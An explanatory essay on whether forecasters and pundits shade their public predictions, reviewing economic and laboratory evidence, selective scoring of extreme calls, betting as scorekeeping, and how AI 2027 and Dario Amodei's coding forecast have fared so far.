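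These conditions suggest that a television pundit has more reason to exaggerate than to follow the consensus. She competes for a few invitations, viewers seldom check her forecasts, and she probably knows better than they do how much she knows. A company economist whose employer relies on every forecast has more reason to be careful. Someone new to television who doubts her own judgment may also be cautious, particularly if being wrong alone would end her career but being wrong along with everyone else would not.

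The contest and reputation models explain forecasts far from the consensus, and the bluffing example explains unjustified near-certainty, but none of them explains a preference for predicting disaster. In the contest model, exaggerated forecasts of boom and bust balance out on average, because a forecaster gains by standing apart in either direction. Marinovic and colleagues get a one-sided bias only when they add a reward for leaning one way, and the bias grows with the reward. If audiences or employers especially reward gloomy forecasts, a forecaster who expects a mild recession has a reason to predict a severe one.

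## Evidence that forecasters shade what they say in public

Economists can't observe what a forecaster believes, so they look for signs of shading in the numbers she publishes. They can compare forecasters who have a lot to gain from publicity with those who have less, or compare signed forecasts with anonymous ones. In an experiment, researchers can also ask the same person for a public forecast and a private one.

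### Employers that gain from publicity

The contest model predicts that forecasters whose employers value publicity most will stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of the next year's American economic growth, published in the December issues of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* from 1976 to 1995. The forecasts came from 129 organisations, from General Motors to consultancies named after their founders.

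The economists reasoned that a manufacturer uses forecasts for its own planning and so wants accuracy, whereas an independent consultancy needs recognition. They expected banks, securities firms and builders of econometric models to fall in between. The table gives the average distance between a forecast and the consensus, in percentage points of growth:

| Type of forecaster | Average distance from the consensus |
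|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Others, such as government agencies and insurers | 0.45 |
| Econometric modellers | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

The order is roughly what they expected, and independent forecasters strayed more than twice as far as corporate ones. But the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in distance.

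Departing from the consensus generally made forecasts less accurate. Of 38 forecasters with long records, only one was more accurate than the consensus over the whole period, and independent forecasters had the largest errors. Anyone who wanted accuracy could have stayed close to the consensus published in the previous month's newsletter, which seldom changed much by December.

These results don't prove that the independents misstated their beliefs. People with unusual views may prefer to work for themselves, and starting a forecasting firm may take overconfidence. A small consultancy might also have poorer information than a large bank. Laster and colleagues call their own evidence "necessarily indirect".

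They also discuss a rival explanation, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. It holds that a forecaster gains from being known as a permanent optimist or pessimist, because journalists who want that view will call her. Unlike in the contest model, she can get publicity without ever being right. If the hypothesis is right, individual forecasters should lean the same way year after year.

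In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce (2004) studied six-month-ahead forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* panel between 1982 and 2002. The newspaper printed each economist's name and employer beside the forecasts. They found that some economists' forecasts were persistently above the panel's average and others' were persistently below it, by more than chance would explain. The Rolodex hypothesis predicts this pattern, but economists who sincerely believe in different models would also produce it.

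Mitchell and Pearce also found that economists whose firms carried their own names strayed further from the average forecast than others. The difference was 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points for interest rates and about 1.7 yen per dollar for the exchange rate. Working for an independent firm made much less difference by itself. These results are more consistent with economists seeking personal publicity than with small firms having poor information.

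When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each person's habits, however, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. People in the panel changed industries only occasionally, so it is hard to tell from the data whether an employer encourages boldness or just happens to employ bold people.

Among the 33 economists on the panel with at least 20 forecasts, none predicted the long-term bond rate or the yen better than a rule that always predicted no change. Eight beat the rule on short-term interest rates, but each by a margin small enough to be luck. Mitchell and Pearce note that such large errors are consistent with an incentive to predict big changes, but forecasters who sincerely overrated their knowledge would also make them.

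### Getting bolder with age

Following the same person over time helps with the problem that different kinds of people choose different jobs. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used the signed year-end forecasts published in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992 by 118 economists and 15 econometric models. He argued that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their distance from the consensus should not depend on how long they had been in the business.

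According to *The Numbers Game* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996), which describes an earlier version of the study, forecasts of economic growth moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience, a fair amount given that growth is often 2% or 3%. Forecasts also became less accurate as forecasters grew older.

Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while the 11 who founded firms in their own names during the period became much bolder, so age itself probably did not make forecasters bolder. Mitchell and Pearce report that the decline in accuracy with age disappears once Lamont accounts for self-employment.

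The founders are perhaps the best field evidence that publicity changes what forecasters say, because the same people made forecasts under different incentives. But there were only 11 of them, and they chose when to leave. An economist might leave a bank because her views had become unorthodox. She would also lose the colleagues who used to argue her out of her wilder forecasts.

The evidence on experience is mixed. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, economists' forecasts moved slightly closer to the average as they gained experience. The interest rate forecasts of someone with ten years on the panel were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average than a newcomer's. The newspaper did not drop people for poor forecasts, but those who had made bold and embarrassing ones may have left by choice, which would make the veterans look more cautious.

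### Signed and anonymous forecasts

A forecaster has less reason to exaggerate or to herd in an anonymous survey, because her answer can't bring her fame or blame. Suppose she privately expects growth of 3% and says so in an anonymous survey, but tells a magazine 3.5%. The half-point difference is shading. A forecaster who gives 3.5% in both places may believe that number and simply be wrong.

In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark repeated Lamont's test on a different panel. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs this survey and does not reveal who made which forecast. Stark's results contradicted Lamont's. Stark attributes the conflict to a methodological difference between the surveys and suggests that a more general theory of forecasting could explain both results.

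Anonymity is an obvious candidate for that difference, and if it is the right one, the contrast suggests that Lamont's veterans were performing for an audience. But the panels also differ in who takes part and in how often they answer, since the Philadelphia survey is quarterly and *Business Week*'s was annual. Two more surveys complicate the picture further:

| Survey | Names published with forecasts? | Forecasters bolder with experience? |
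|---|---|---|
| *Business Week* | Yes | Yes |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Yes | No, slightly less bold |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | No |
| Livingston Survey | No | No |

Forecasters signed their predictions in both *Business Week* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but the more experienced ones were bolder only in the *Business Week* panel. This suggests that signing a forecast isn't enough to make experienced people bolder. However, the panels may have differed because of what was being forecast. Lamont studied *Business Week* forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, while Mitchell and Pearce studied only the *Wall Street Journal* panel's forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates. Laster and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more when a forecast bears directly on investments.

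The Livingston result comes from Pons-Novell (2003), which Mitchell and Pearce summarise. Pons-Novell found no effect of age, but distance from the consensus varied between industries, much as in the *Blue Chip* data. This variation is hard to explain by publicity, because the survey does not name its respondents. Perhaps forecasters in different industries really hold different views.

Anonymity may also fail to remove the incentive. An economist who has told her clients to expect 3.5% may give an anonymous survey the same figure out of habit or to avoid maintaining two sets of forecasts. Her anonymous answer would then be no more honest than her public one. Anonymous forecasts can also be sincere but careless, because people may put less thought into answers that don't carry their names. The same doubts apply to comparing anonymous surveys of AI researchers with the public statements of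 famous researchers.

### Going too far from the consensus

A forecaster may be far from the consensus because she knows something others don't, so distance alone doesn't show that she is exaggerating. A better test is whether forecasts above the consensus tend to turn out too high and those below it too low. If a forecaster gives her information the right weight, her distance from the consensus will not predict whether her forecast is too high or too low.

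Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) ran this test on forecasts of the interest rate on American Treasury bills. Laster and colleagues report that when a forecaster raised her prediction by 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) relative to the previous month's consensus, her error rose by 5.6 to 7.9 basis points on average. She would therefore have been more accurate if she had gone only 2 to 4 basis points above that consensus.

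Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that the forecasters were sincerely overconfident. They argued that a forecaster who wanted to seem able would be unlikely to choose a pattern of forecasts typical of poor forecasters. Laster and colleagues replied that forecasters build their reputations by having been right, and that few people study their pattern of forecasts. The data are consistent with both explanations.

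More recently, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found a similar excess in how people revise their forecasts. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, they report that individual forecasters typically react too strongly to information, while the consensus reacts too weakly. Both can happen at once because each forecaster may overreact to what she has learned but know little of what her colleagues have learned. They explain the pattern by how people form beliefs, without assuming that forecasters act strategically.

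*Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that people who don't call themselves professional forecasters also revise their forecasts too much. They presumably have less professional reputation to protect, so at least part of the excessive revision seems to be honest error. Professionals could still be revising even more for strategic reasons.

The statistical pattern itself is also less secure than it looks. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) tested whether regressions like these could predict forecasters' errors in data not used to estimate them. The regressions often predicted poorly, though a persistent bias in interest-rate forecasts was one of the exceptions. If a bias is too unstable for an outsider to correct, it is hard to be confident that forecasters chose it.

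### Stock analysts

Economists have far more data on brokerage analysts, because many analysts forecast the same companies' earnings and the companies soon publish the results. Studies seem to disagree about whether these analysts exaggerate or herd, but some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of boldness.

Zitzewitz (2001), in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Who Herds?* by testing how often forecasts were too high or too low. If an analyst honestly reports her median estimate, the outcome should be above it half the time and below it half the time, whichever side of the consensus she is on. They found that forecasts above the consensus were too high more than half the time, and forecasts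 below it were too low more than half the time, a pattern they call anti-herding.

The earlier forecaster, who had a signal of 4% when everybody else expected 2%, shows how the test works. Her signal and the consensus each had a standard deviation of one percentage point. If she honestly says 3%, the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower. If she exaggerates and says 3.24%, she has a 63% chance of being too high. If she herds and says 2.5%, that chance falls to 24%. But like Ehrbeck and Waldmann's test, this one can't distinguish exaggeration from sincere overconfidence.

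Other studies find the opposite pressure, at least on beginners. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. These results support the model in which young forecasters are cautious and older ones exaggerate. They agree with Lamont's finding about economists but not with the *Wall Street Journal* panel. The young analysts' caution may be partly sincere, because someone new to a company has good reason to take her colleagues' views seriously.

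Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. They classified a revised forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. An analyst who moves towards the consensus because she has learned from it therefore counts as herding, even if she reports exactly what she believes.

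Bold forecasts can be more accurate without anyone shading anything. Imagine two honest analysts who start from the same common expectation, which is typically wrong by one unit. One has information nine times as precise as the common expectation, and the other has information one ninth as precise. Each gives her information the weight it deserves:

| | Typical distance from the common expectation | Typical error |
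|---|---|---|
| Well-informed analyst | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Poorly informed analyst | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The well-informed analyst is both bolder and more accurate. An exaggerated forecast can also be more accurate than a cautious one. The forecaster with the signal of 4% has an expected squared error of 0.50 if she honestly says 3%, 0.56 if she exaggerates and says 3.24%, and 0.75 if she herds and says 2.5%. So Clement and Tse could be right that bold analysts are more accurate, and Bernhardt and colleagues could also be right that analysts exaggerate.

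Employers and clients check an analyst's forecasts more closely than anyone checks a talk-show guest's, so the finding that bold analysts are more accurate gives little reason to trust a bold pundit.

### Advisers in the laboratory

Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up an experimental market in which advisers earned rewards when customers chose to hire them. They concluded that customers rewarded confidence without adequately punishing error, and so were "getting what they paid for". An adviser in such a market has good reason to exaggerate her confidence. It is less clear what she would do if exaggerating drove customers away.

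Van Zant, in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), tested this with 216 online workers. They saw a year of monthly prices for each of ten real but unnamed shares, predicted whether the next price would be above or below a given level, and gave the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%. About half made their judgments in private. The others were advisers, and a partner saw their confidence and decided whether to pay for the prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle.

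The partner was really a computer program based on the choices of earlier participants. In the first round, each additional percentage point of confidence raised the adviser's odds of being hired by 5%. In later rounds, each additional point lowered her odds by 5% if her last prediction had been wrong, and made no difference if it had been right. An adviser who noticed this would have toned down her confidence.

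Advisers remained more overconfident than the private group throughout, including in the tenth round. Private participants became a little less confident after a mistake, while advisers did not, though this difference could be due to chance.

Van Zant's explanation is that people are so used to displaying confidence to promote themselves that they keep doing it when it fails. Ten rounds of noisy feedback may also have been too few for the advisers to learn. Those whose hiring record showed a very clear penalty might have adapted, but there were only 16 of them. Pundits get much slower feedback than these advisers did, and they seldom find out why a programme has stopped inviting them.

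The audience accounted for only a small part of the overconfidence. Participants' average confidence was 81%, but they were right only 53% of the time, a gap of 28 percentage points. Van Zant's figures imply that advisers were about three points more confident than private participants. However, the private participants had no financial reason to report their confidence honestly, so their answers may not accurately reflect their beliefs.

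His second experiment dealt with that problem. Its 362 participants each judged five shares, first as an adviser and then in private. The private judgments earned points under a version of the Brier score, which rewards honesty. Some participants stated the chance that "I can accurately tell you" whether the price would be above or below the given level, while others stated the chance that it would be above, or below, that level.

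People who rated their own ability to tell whether an event would happen were more confident in public than in private, by about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who rated the chance of the event, there was no detectable difference. Gaertig and Simmons drew this distinction between doubting oneself and regarding an event as uncertain. If this pattern carries over to the media, a pundit may exaggerate more when asked how sure she is than when asked how likely a recession is.

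Both groups looked at the same shares a second time after making their public judgments, but confidence clearly fell only among people who had rated themselves. The second look alone therefore probably doesn't explain the drop. In Van Zant's later studies, advisers expressed more confidence than they privately felt when seeming competent would benefit them, which supports self-interest as the motive over a sincere wish to give clients useful advice.

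Participants in the second experiment were still overconfident in private, even when honest answers improved their chance of a prize. Their confidence averaged 76% across both roles, but they were right 54% of the time. They therefore believed most of what an audience would have heard as exaggeration, at least in a task where almost nobody could predict the outcome.

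## How luck and poor scorekeeping keep inaccurate forecasters prominent

A forecaster who sincerely believes her exaggerated forecasts can still become famous if one comes true and nobody counts the rest. Suppose a stock-market crash has a 5% chance of happening each year. Each year, most forecasters say 5%, while a few sincerely say 90%. When a crash comes, journalists look for the people who predicted it and find only those who said 90%.

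Suppose a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, and some forecasters always say 90%. Their average Brier score is 0.77 (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.81), where lower is better, against 0.05 for those who always say 5%. But the chance of at least one crash is 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty, so the forecasters who always say 90% have a fair chance of becoming famous at some point in their careers. This can happen even if all the forecasters report what they believe and the audience has no preference for confidence.

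Some forecasters who call a crash may have real skill. Imagine 100 forecasters, of whom ten predict a crash every year, two are skilled and foresee half of all crashes, and 88 always put the chance of a crash at 5%. After a crash, about eleven people can claim to have called it, and on average one of them is skilled. A forecaster who called the crash therefore has about a 9% chance of being skilled, compared with 2% for one picked at random. If she also calls the next crash, that chance falls to about 5%, because the people who predict a crash every year never miss one, while the skilled forecasters miss half. A record of not predicting crashes in quiet years would be better evidence of her skill.

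### Being right about something unlikely

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, even when the forecaster doesn't repeat the same prediction every year. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to one piece of information predict extreme outcomes more often, so they are also right about them more often.

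The growth forecasters from the contest model can show how large this effect might be. Everybody expects growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each forecaster also has a private signal. Growth turns out to be 4.5%, and anyone who forecast at least 4% can claim to have called the boom:

| Private signal | How the forecaster uses it | Chance that she called the boom | Average squared error over all years |
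|---|---|---|---|
| As precise as the common expectation | Gives it the right weight | 7% | 0.50 |
| As precise as the common expectation | Takes it at face value | 69% | 1.00 |
| Nine times as precise | Gives it the right weight | 80% | 0.10 |
| Nine times as precise | Takes it at face value | 93% | 0.11 |

When signals are mediocre, a forecaster who takes her signal at face value is ten times as likely to predict the boom as one who gives her signal the proper weight, even though the first forecaster's average squared error is twice as large.

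Denrell and Fang tested the idea on the *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists, which Mitchell and Pearce also used. According to Keohane (2011, *That guy who called the big one?*), they took about 50 economists' forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% higher or lower than the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records in general. The one who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst record of all. Denrell told the *Harvard Business Review* (2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*) that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

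One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while others expected both to fall. He was right and ranked first. In the two previous rankings, he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In two laboratory experiments, Denrell and Fang again found that people whose wild predictions came true were, on average, poor forecasters. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell said that the participants who made wild predictions tolerated risk and didn't mind standing apart. If so, some people make bold forecasts because of their temperament, whether or not they want publicity.

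The survey evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The 41.5% figure is for one man, and Daily Speculations, an investment blog, criticised the study for using only three years of data. The threshold for an extreme outcome was also rather low. American short-term interest rates were near 1% for part of this period, so if the average forecast was 1.0%, an outcome of 1.2% would have counted as extreme.

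Denrell says he and Fang chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But the newspaper printed the forecasters' names, so some of the bad ones may have made risky predictions in the hope of getting publicity.

### When a bold call does show skill

Denrell's further claim that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is too strong as a general rule. A correct extreme call is good evidence of skill when skilled forecasters would make such calls much more often than unskilled ones. This requires that the event was foreseeable and that few people predict such events on bad grounds. If a chemist warns that an untested compound will explode, and it does, her colleagues should be impressed, because hardly anyone predicts explosions. A correct recession forecast is weaker evidence of skill because many people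 predict recessions.

Denrell accepts something like this condition when he contrasts sprinting with trading. Only a very fast runner can win an Olympic 100 metres, but chance plays a large part in trading, so an unskilled trader can easily have a great year. In the table, a well-informed forecaster who weighs her signal properly has an 80% chance of calling the boom, and a poorly informed one who overreacts has a 69% chance. Because these chances are similar, the call reveals little about which kind of forecaster made it, and the answer depends mainly on how many of each there are.

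The economist Nouriel Roubini's record is hard to judge. In 2006 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, an oil shock and a deep recession. The financial crisis made him famous. Keohane points out that in January 2009 Roubini predicted oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year at just under $80. Keohane adds that in March Roubini predicted the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115.

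Keohane suggests that Roubini's foresight may be no better than an ordinary person's. But a journalist's selection of a few failed predictions doesn't establish a track record, and neither does one success. In 2006, Roubini also predicted where the trouble would start, which a lucky pessimist is less likely to get right than the recession itself.

### Scoring only the disasters

Journalists seldom ask who was right about a year in which nothing happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster’s Dilemma*, collect headlines that illustrate the habit, such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so", and use a simulation to show what it does to the rankings. Each outcome in the simulation combines a predictable part with luck. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and the uninformed one always forecasts the long-run average. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect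 forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, an enormous bias when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average squared error:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst of the three when judged on all outcomes, but the best when judged only on the highest 5%. Likewise, in the crash example, the forecasters who said 90% have a Brier score of 0.01 in crash years alone, and those who said 5% have a score of 0.90.

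To avoid this trap, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts that gave similar values, instead of sorting them by outcome, and then averaging what happened in each group. Anyone who collected all the 90% forecasts of a crash would find that a crash followed 5% of them.

John Cochrane argues in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that many movements of the economy are unpredictable, so failing to forecast a crash does not prove incompetence. In his view, the forecasters who put the chance of a crash at 5% beforehand had the probability exactly right.

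The public can also punish forecasters too harshly for a disaster they didn't predict, which gives scientists a reason to overstate the next danger. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and an official on trial over the failure to warn the public. A court sentenced them to six years in prison in 2012, though the scientists were acquitted in 2015.

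### Why misses cost so little

Most pundits' predictions are too vague to record and score. If someone predicts a crash but gives no date, the prediction can never be proved wrong, because the crash could still come. Someone who says a war "could" break out might mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and will seem right whether or not it does. "The economy will struggle" fits anything from slow growth to a depression.

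Even when a forecast is clear, the audience may forget it before it can be checked. A pundit who says that a currency will collapse within fifteen years will remember the forecast if it comes true, but if it fails, few of her original viewers will still be around to object, and the programme may have ended.

Making many predictions also helps. Keohane quotes the economist Edgar Fiedler's advice to colleagues, "If you must forecast, forecast often." Ten unrelated predictions with a 10% chance each give a pundit a 65% chance of at least one hit, which she can mention in interviews.

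Pundits can sometimes deflect criticism of a clearly wrong forecast by defending it on grounds other than accuracy. In March 2008 the television host Jim Cramer told viewers that the investment bank Bear Stearns was "fine", about a week before it collapsed. Smith and Wooten report that he later defended himself by suggesting that too much negativity would have caused a mass panic.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the current interest in forecasting grew out of exasperation with pundits who had been certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some apologised but soon went back to telling people what to believe. The blog also warns against ignoring a pundit after a single error, because good forecasters make them too. Readers need something like a win-loss record, but compiling one takes far more work than remembering one spectacular success or failure.

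### Betting as a form of scorekeeping

A bet solves several of these problems because the two sides have to agree on what would settle it and when. The best-known attempt to use one against a pundit came just before the 2012 American presidential election. Nate Silver, whose FiveThirtyEight blog appeared in the *New York Times*, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012) quotes the television host Joe Scarborough as saying that anybody who thought the race was "anything but a tossup" was an ideologue.

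Silver replied on Twitter by offering Scarborough a $1,000 bet. Scarborough would give the money to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would if Mitt Romney won. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* reports that Silver later raised the stake to $2,000, when his estimate of Obama's chance of winning had reached 80.9%. Anyone who really thought the race was a toss-up should have found these terms fair.

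Mediaite's *NY Times’ Public Editor Deems Nate Silver’s Wager On Obama Win ‘Inappropriate’* reports that Margaret Sullivan, whose job as the newspaper's public editor was to assess its journalism, agreed with Silver that a close popular vote did not make each candidate equally likely to win. But she called the bet a "bad idea". Benton's *NYT public editor* quotes her as saying that it was inappropriate for a *Times* journalist and would help critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan trying to sway the result.

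Other journalists disagreed about whether she was right. Rieder (2012), in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, thought she was "way off base", while CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) said she was probably right on the narrow point.

The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Nate Silver's bet in the Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that betting discourages bullshit because it costs a bullshitter more than an honest person. To address the worry about partisanship, Tabarrok suggested that Silver's newspaper should bet part of his salary for him, at the odds his model implied. The newspaper would choose the side at random and tell Silver which one only after the election, so he would have no reason to want either candidate to win.

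The random choice deals with Sullivan's objection, but it also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose Silver believed Obama had a 60% chance of winning but published 80%. A contract that pays $100 if Obama wins would then be priced at $80, and the newspaper would choose at random whether to buy or sell it for him. He would expect to lose $20 if it bought and gain $20 if it sold, so he would expect to break even overall, whatever number he published.

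Publishing his honest estimate would only reduce Silver's risk. The average square of his gain or loss is proportional to his expected Brier score, so it is smallest when he publishes what he believes. Here honesty would reduce his typical gain or loss from about $53 to about $49, a weak incentive compared with fame. If a critic who also believed 60% could choose which side of the bet to take, the exaggeration would cost Silver $20 on average. An open offer to bet at one's published odds penalizes exaggeration in much the same way.

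Obama won, but one result was only weak evidence about which man had the better forecast. Silver gave Obama an 80.9% chance when he raised the stake, while a toss-up means 50%. A reader who had thought the two figures equally plausible should have concluded after the election that Silver's had a 62% chance of being the right one. Bets, like other ways of scoring forecasts, have to be repeated to show who is more accurate.

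It is also hard to get people who are wrong to bet, which Bryan Caplan says is "like pulling teeth" (quoted in Econlib 2013). Declining a bet proves little, because people may dislike gambling or have no money to spare. Accepting one can mislead too. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok discusses a man called Noah who had arranged his bets so that he could not lose, which meant they did not reveal his beliefs. Tabarrok replies that many bets are too unusual to offset in this way, and that the prospect of losing money makes people think more carefully.

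Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen objects to any duty to bet. In Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), he worries that such a duty would become a tax on ideas. He adds that scholars' real bets are their investment portfolios, which he still thinks they should be able to keep private. His worry seems reasonable for someone exploring an idea, but less so for a pundit who says something "will" happen.

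### What audiences want from pundits

Robin Hanson, an economist who advocates betting, thinks poor scorekeeping persists because few people want it to improve. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that pundits offer their audiences benefits that don't depend on accurate forecasts. Pundits entertain and educate, and people can seem well read by quoting the same few famous names. Audiences also enjoy associating themselves with somebody impressive who has a clear philosophical position. Hedgehogs, Tetlock's name for experts with one big idea, fill this role well because they are easy to understand and classify.

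Hanson's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He says television stations don't usually choose weather forecasters for their accuracy. A reporter told him that a large media firm in the Washington area had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. He had also tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets would be cheaper and more accurate but still turned him down. He suggests that managers don't want a record showing that respected people doubted a project that later failed. This is plausible, but he may be biased about the companies' reasons because they rejected his product.

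The experiments on advice suggest that he goes a little too far. Participants in the study by Sah and colleagues relied heavily on free information about an adviser's accuracy. But unlike a television audience, they could win money by being accurate. Hanson's theory fits the television audience better, and it also explains why Pat Buchanan stayed on the air despite a D grade from a website.

If Hanson is right, publishing scores will change little unless people also think less of pundits who score badly. He compares this with punctuality. In some cultures people kept arriving late long after reliable clocks became common, while in others they arrive on time because everyone remembers who was late. He wants it to be shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to bet. He thinks people claim to care more about accuracy than they do, and that exposing this hypocrisy might embarrass them into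 caring.

Silver's career suggests that a visible record can attract an audience when the conditions are right. He became famous for picking the winner in 49 of 50 states in 2008 and in all 50 in 2012. Elections have a fixed date and a usually undisputed winner, and much of the country watches the results. But the public judged him by the number of states he got right, which is a crude score. Many states were never in doubt, and close states tend to swing together, so 50 out of 50 is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. Denrell, who thinks Silver is a good forecaster, notes that he was saying much the same as many others, with more precision.

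Some forecasts on other subjects are now clear enough to score. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and specified how many people must die and over what period. But if no catastrophe happens, nobody can score the answers until 2100, when most of the experts will be dead.

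## How well-known AI forecasters have done so far

Many AI forecasts have deadlines well before 2100, and some of those deadlines have passed. Nearly all of these forecasts are about how fast the technology improves, not whether it will do harm. Several famous forecasters have overestimated the pace of improvement, while panels of less visible experts have tended to underestimate it.

### The AI 2027 scenario

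*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about how AI might develop. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over programming at a leading company during 2027 and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by the end of that year.

In 2021, AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a blog post forecasting the years up to 2026. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a reader who didn't notice the date could mistake the 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. (Astral Codex Ten's author helped write AI 2027.) OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published the forecast. AI 2027 is a fairer test of his forecasting, since he is well known partly because the 2021 forecast did well.

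The story attaches no probabilities to its events, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated its pace instead. If the story had revenue growing by some amount in eight months and it really took twelve, the pace would be 8/12, or 67%. Taking their numerical predictions together, they found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the story's pace. Individual predictions varied a good deal:

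| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

A pace of 65% would delay the story's climax but not rule it out. The roughly 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would stretch to about 32, so the events the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pushes their estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

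They were grading their own work, but they don't seem to have scored themselves especially generously. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they think matters less than what the systems can do.

They were more generous in grading their prediction about the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. Progress ran at 104% of the pace their model implied but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph, so 66% seems the right grade for the public forecast.

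The verbal predictions are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of them to be on pace, though they admit that a long passage on how companies train their models was already true when they published it. The story also included a prediction that chatbots would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo count the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 as only a potential counterexample, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

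In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may be due to their dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also conceded that the survey they had chosen to track public attention to AI did not show the predicted increase, and that China, unlike in the story, did not appear to have merged its main AI projects.

The year in the title is also earlier than the authors' median dates, by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. When the story appeared, Lifland's median date for AI that could take over programming was 2030. By February 2026, his was the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. They publish these dates, but far more people know the title. The story's most dramatic claims are not yet due, and the February grades cover only its first few months.

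### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. On 10 March 2025, he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

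Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei's twelve-month forecast accurately in its article, but the photo caption overstated his certainty by having him say that AI *will* be writing all code "this time next year".

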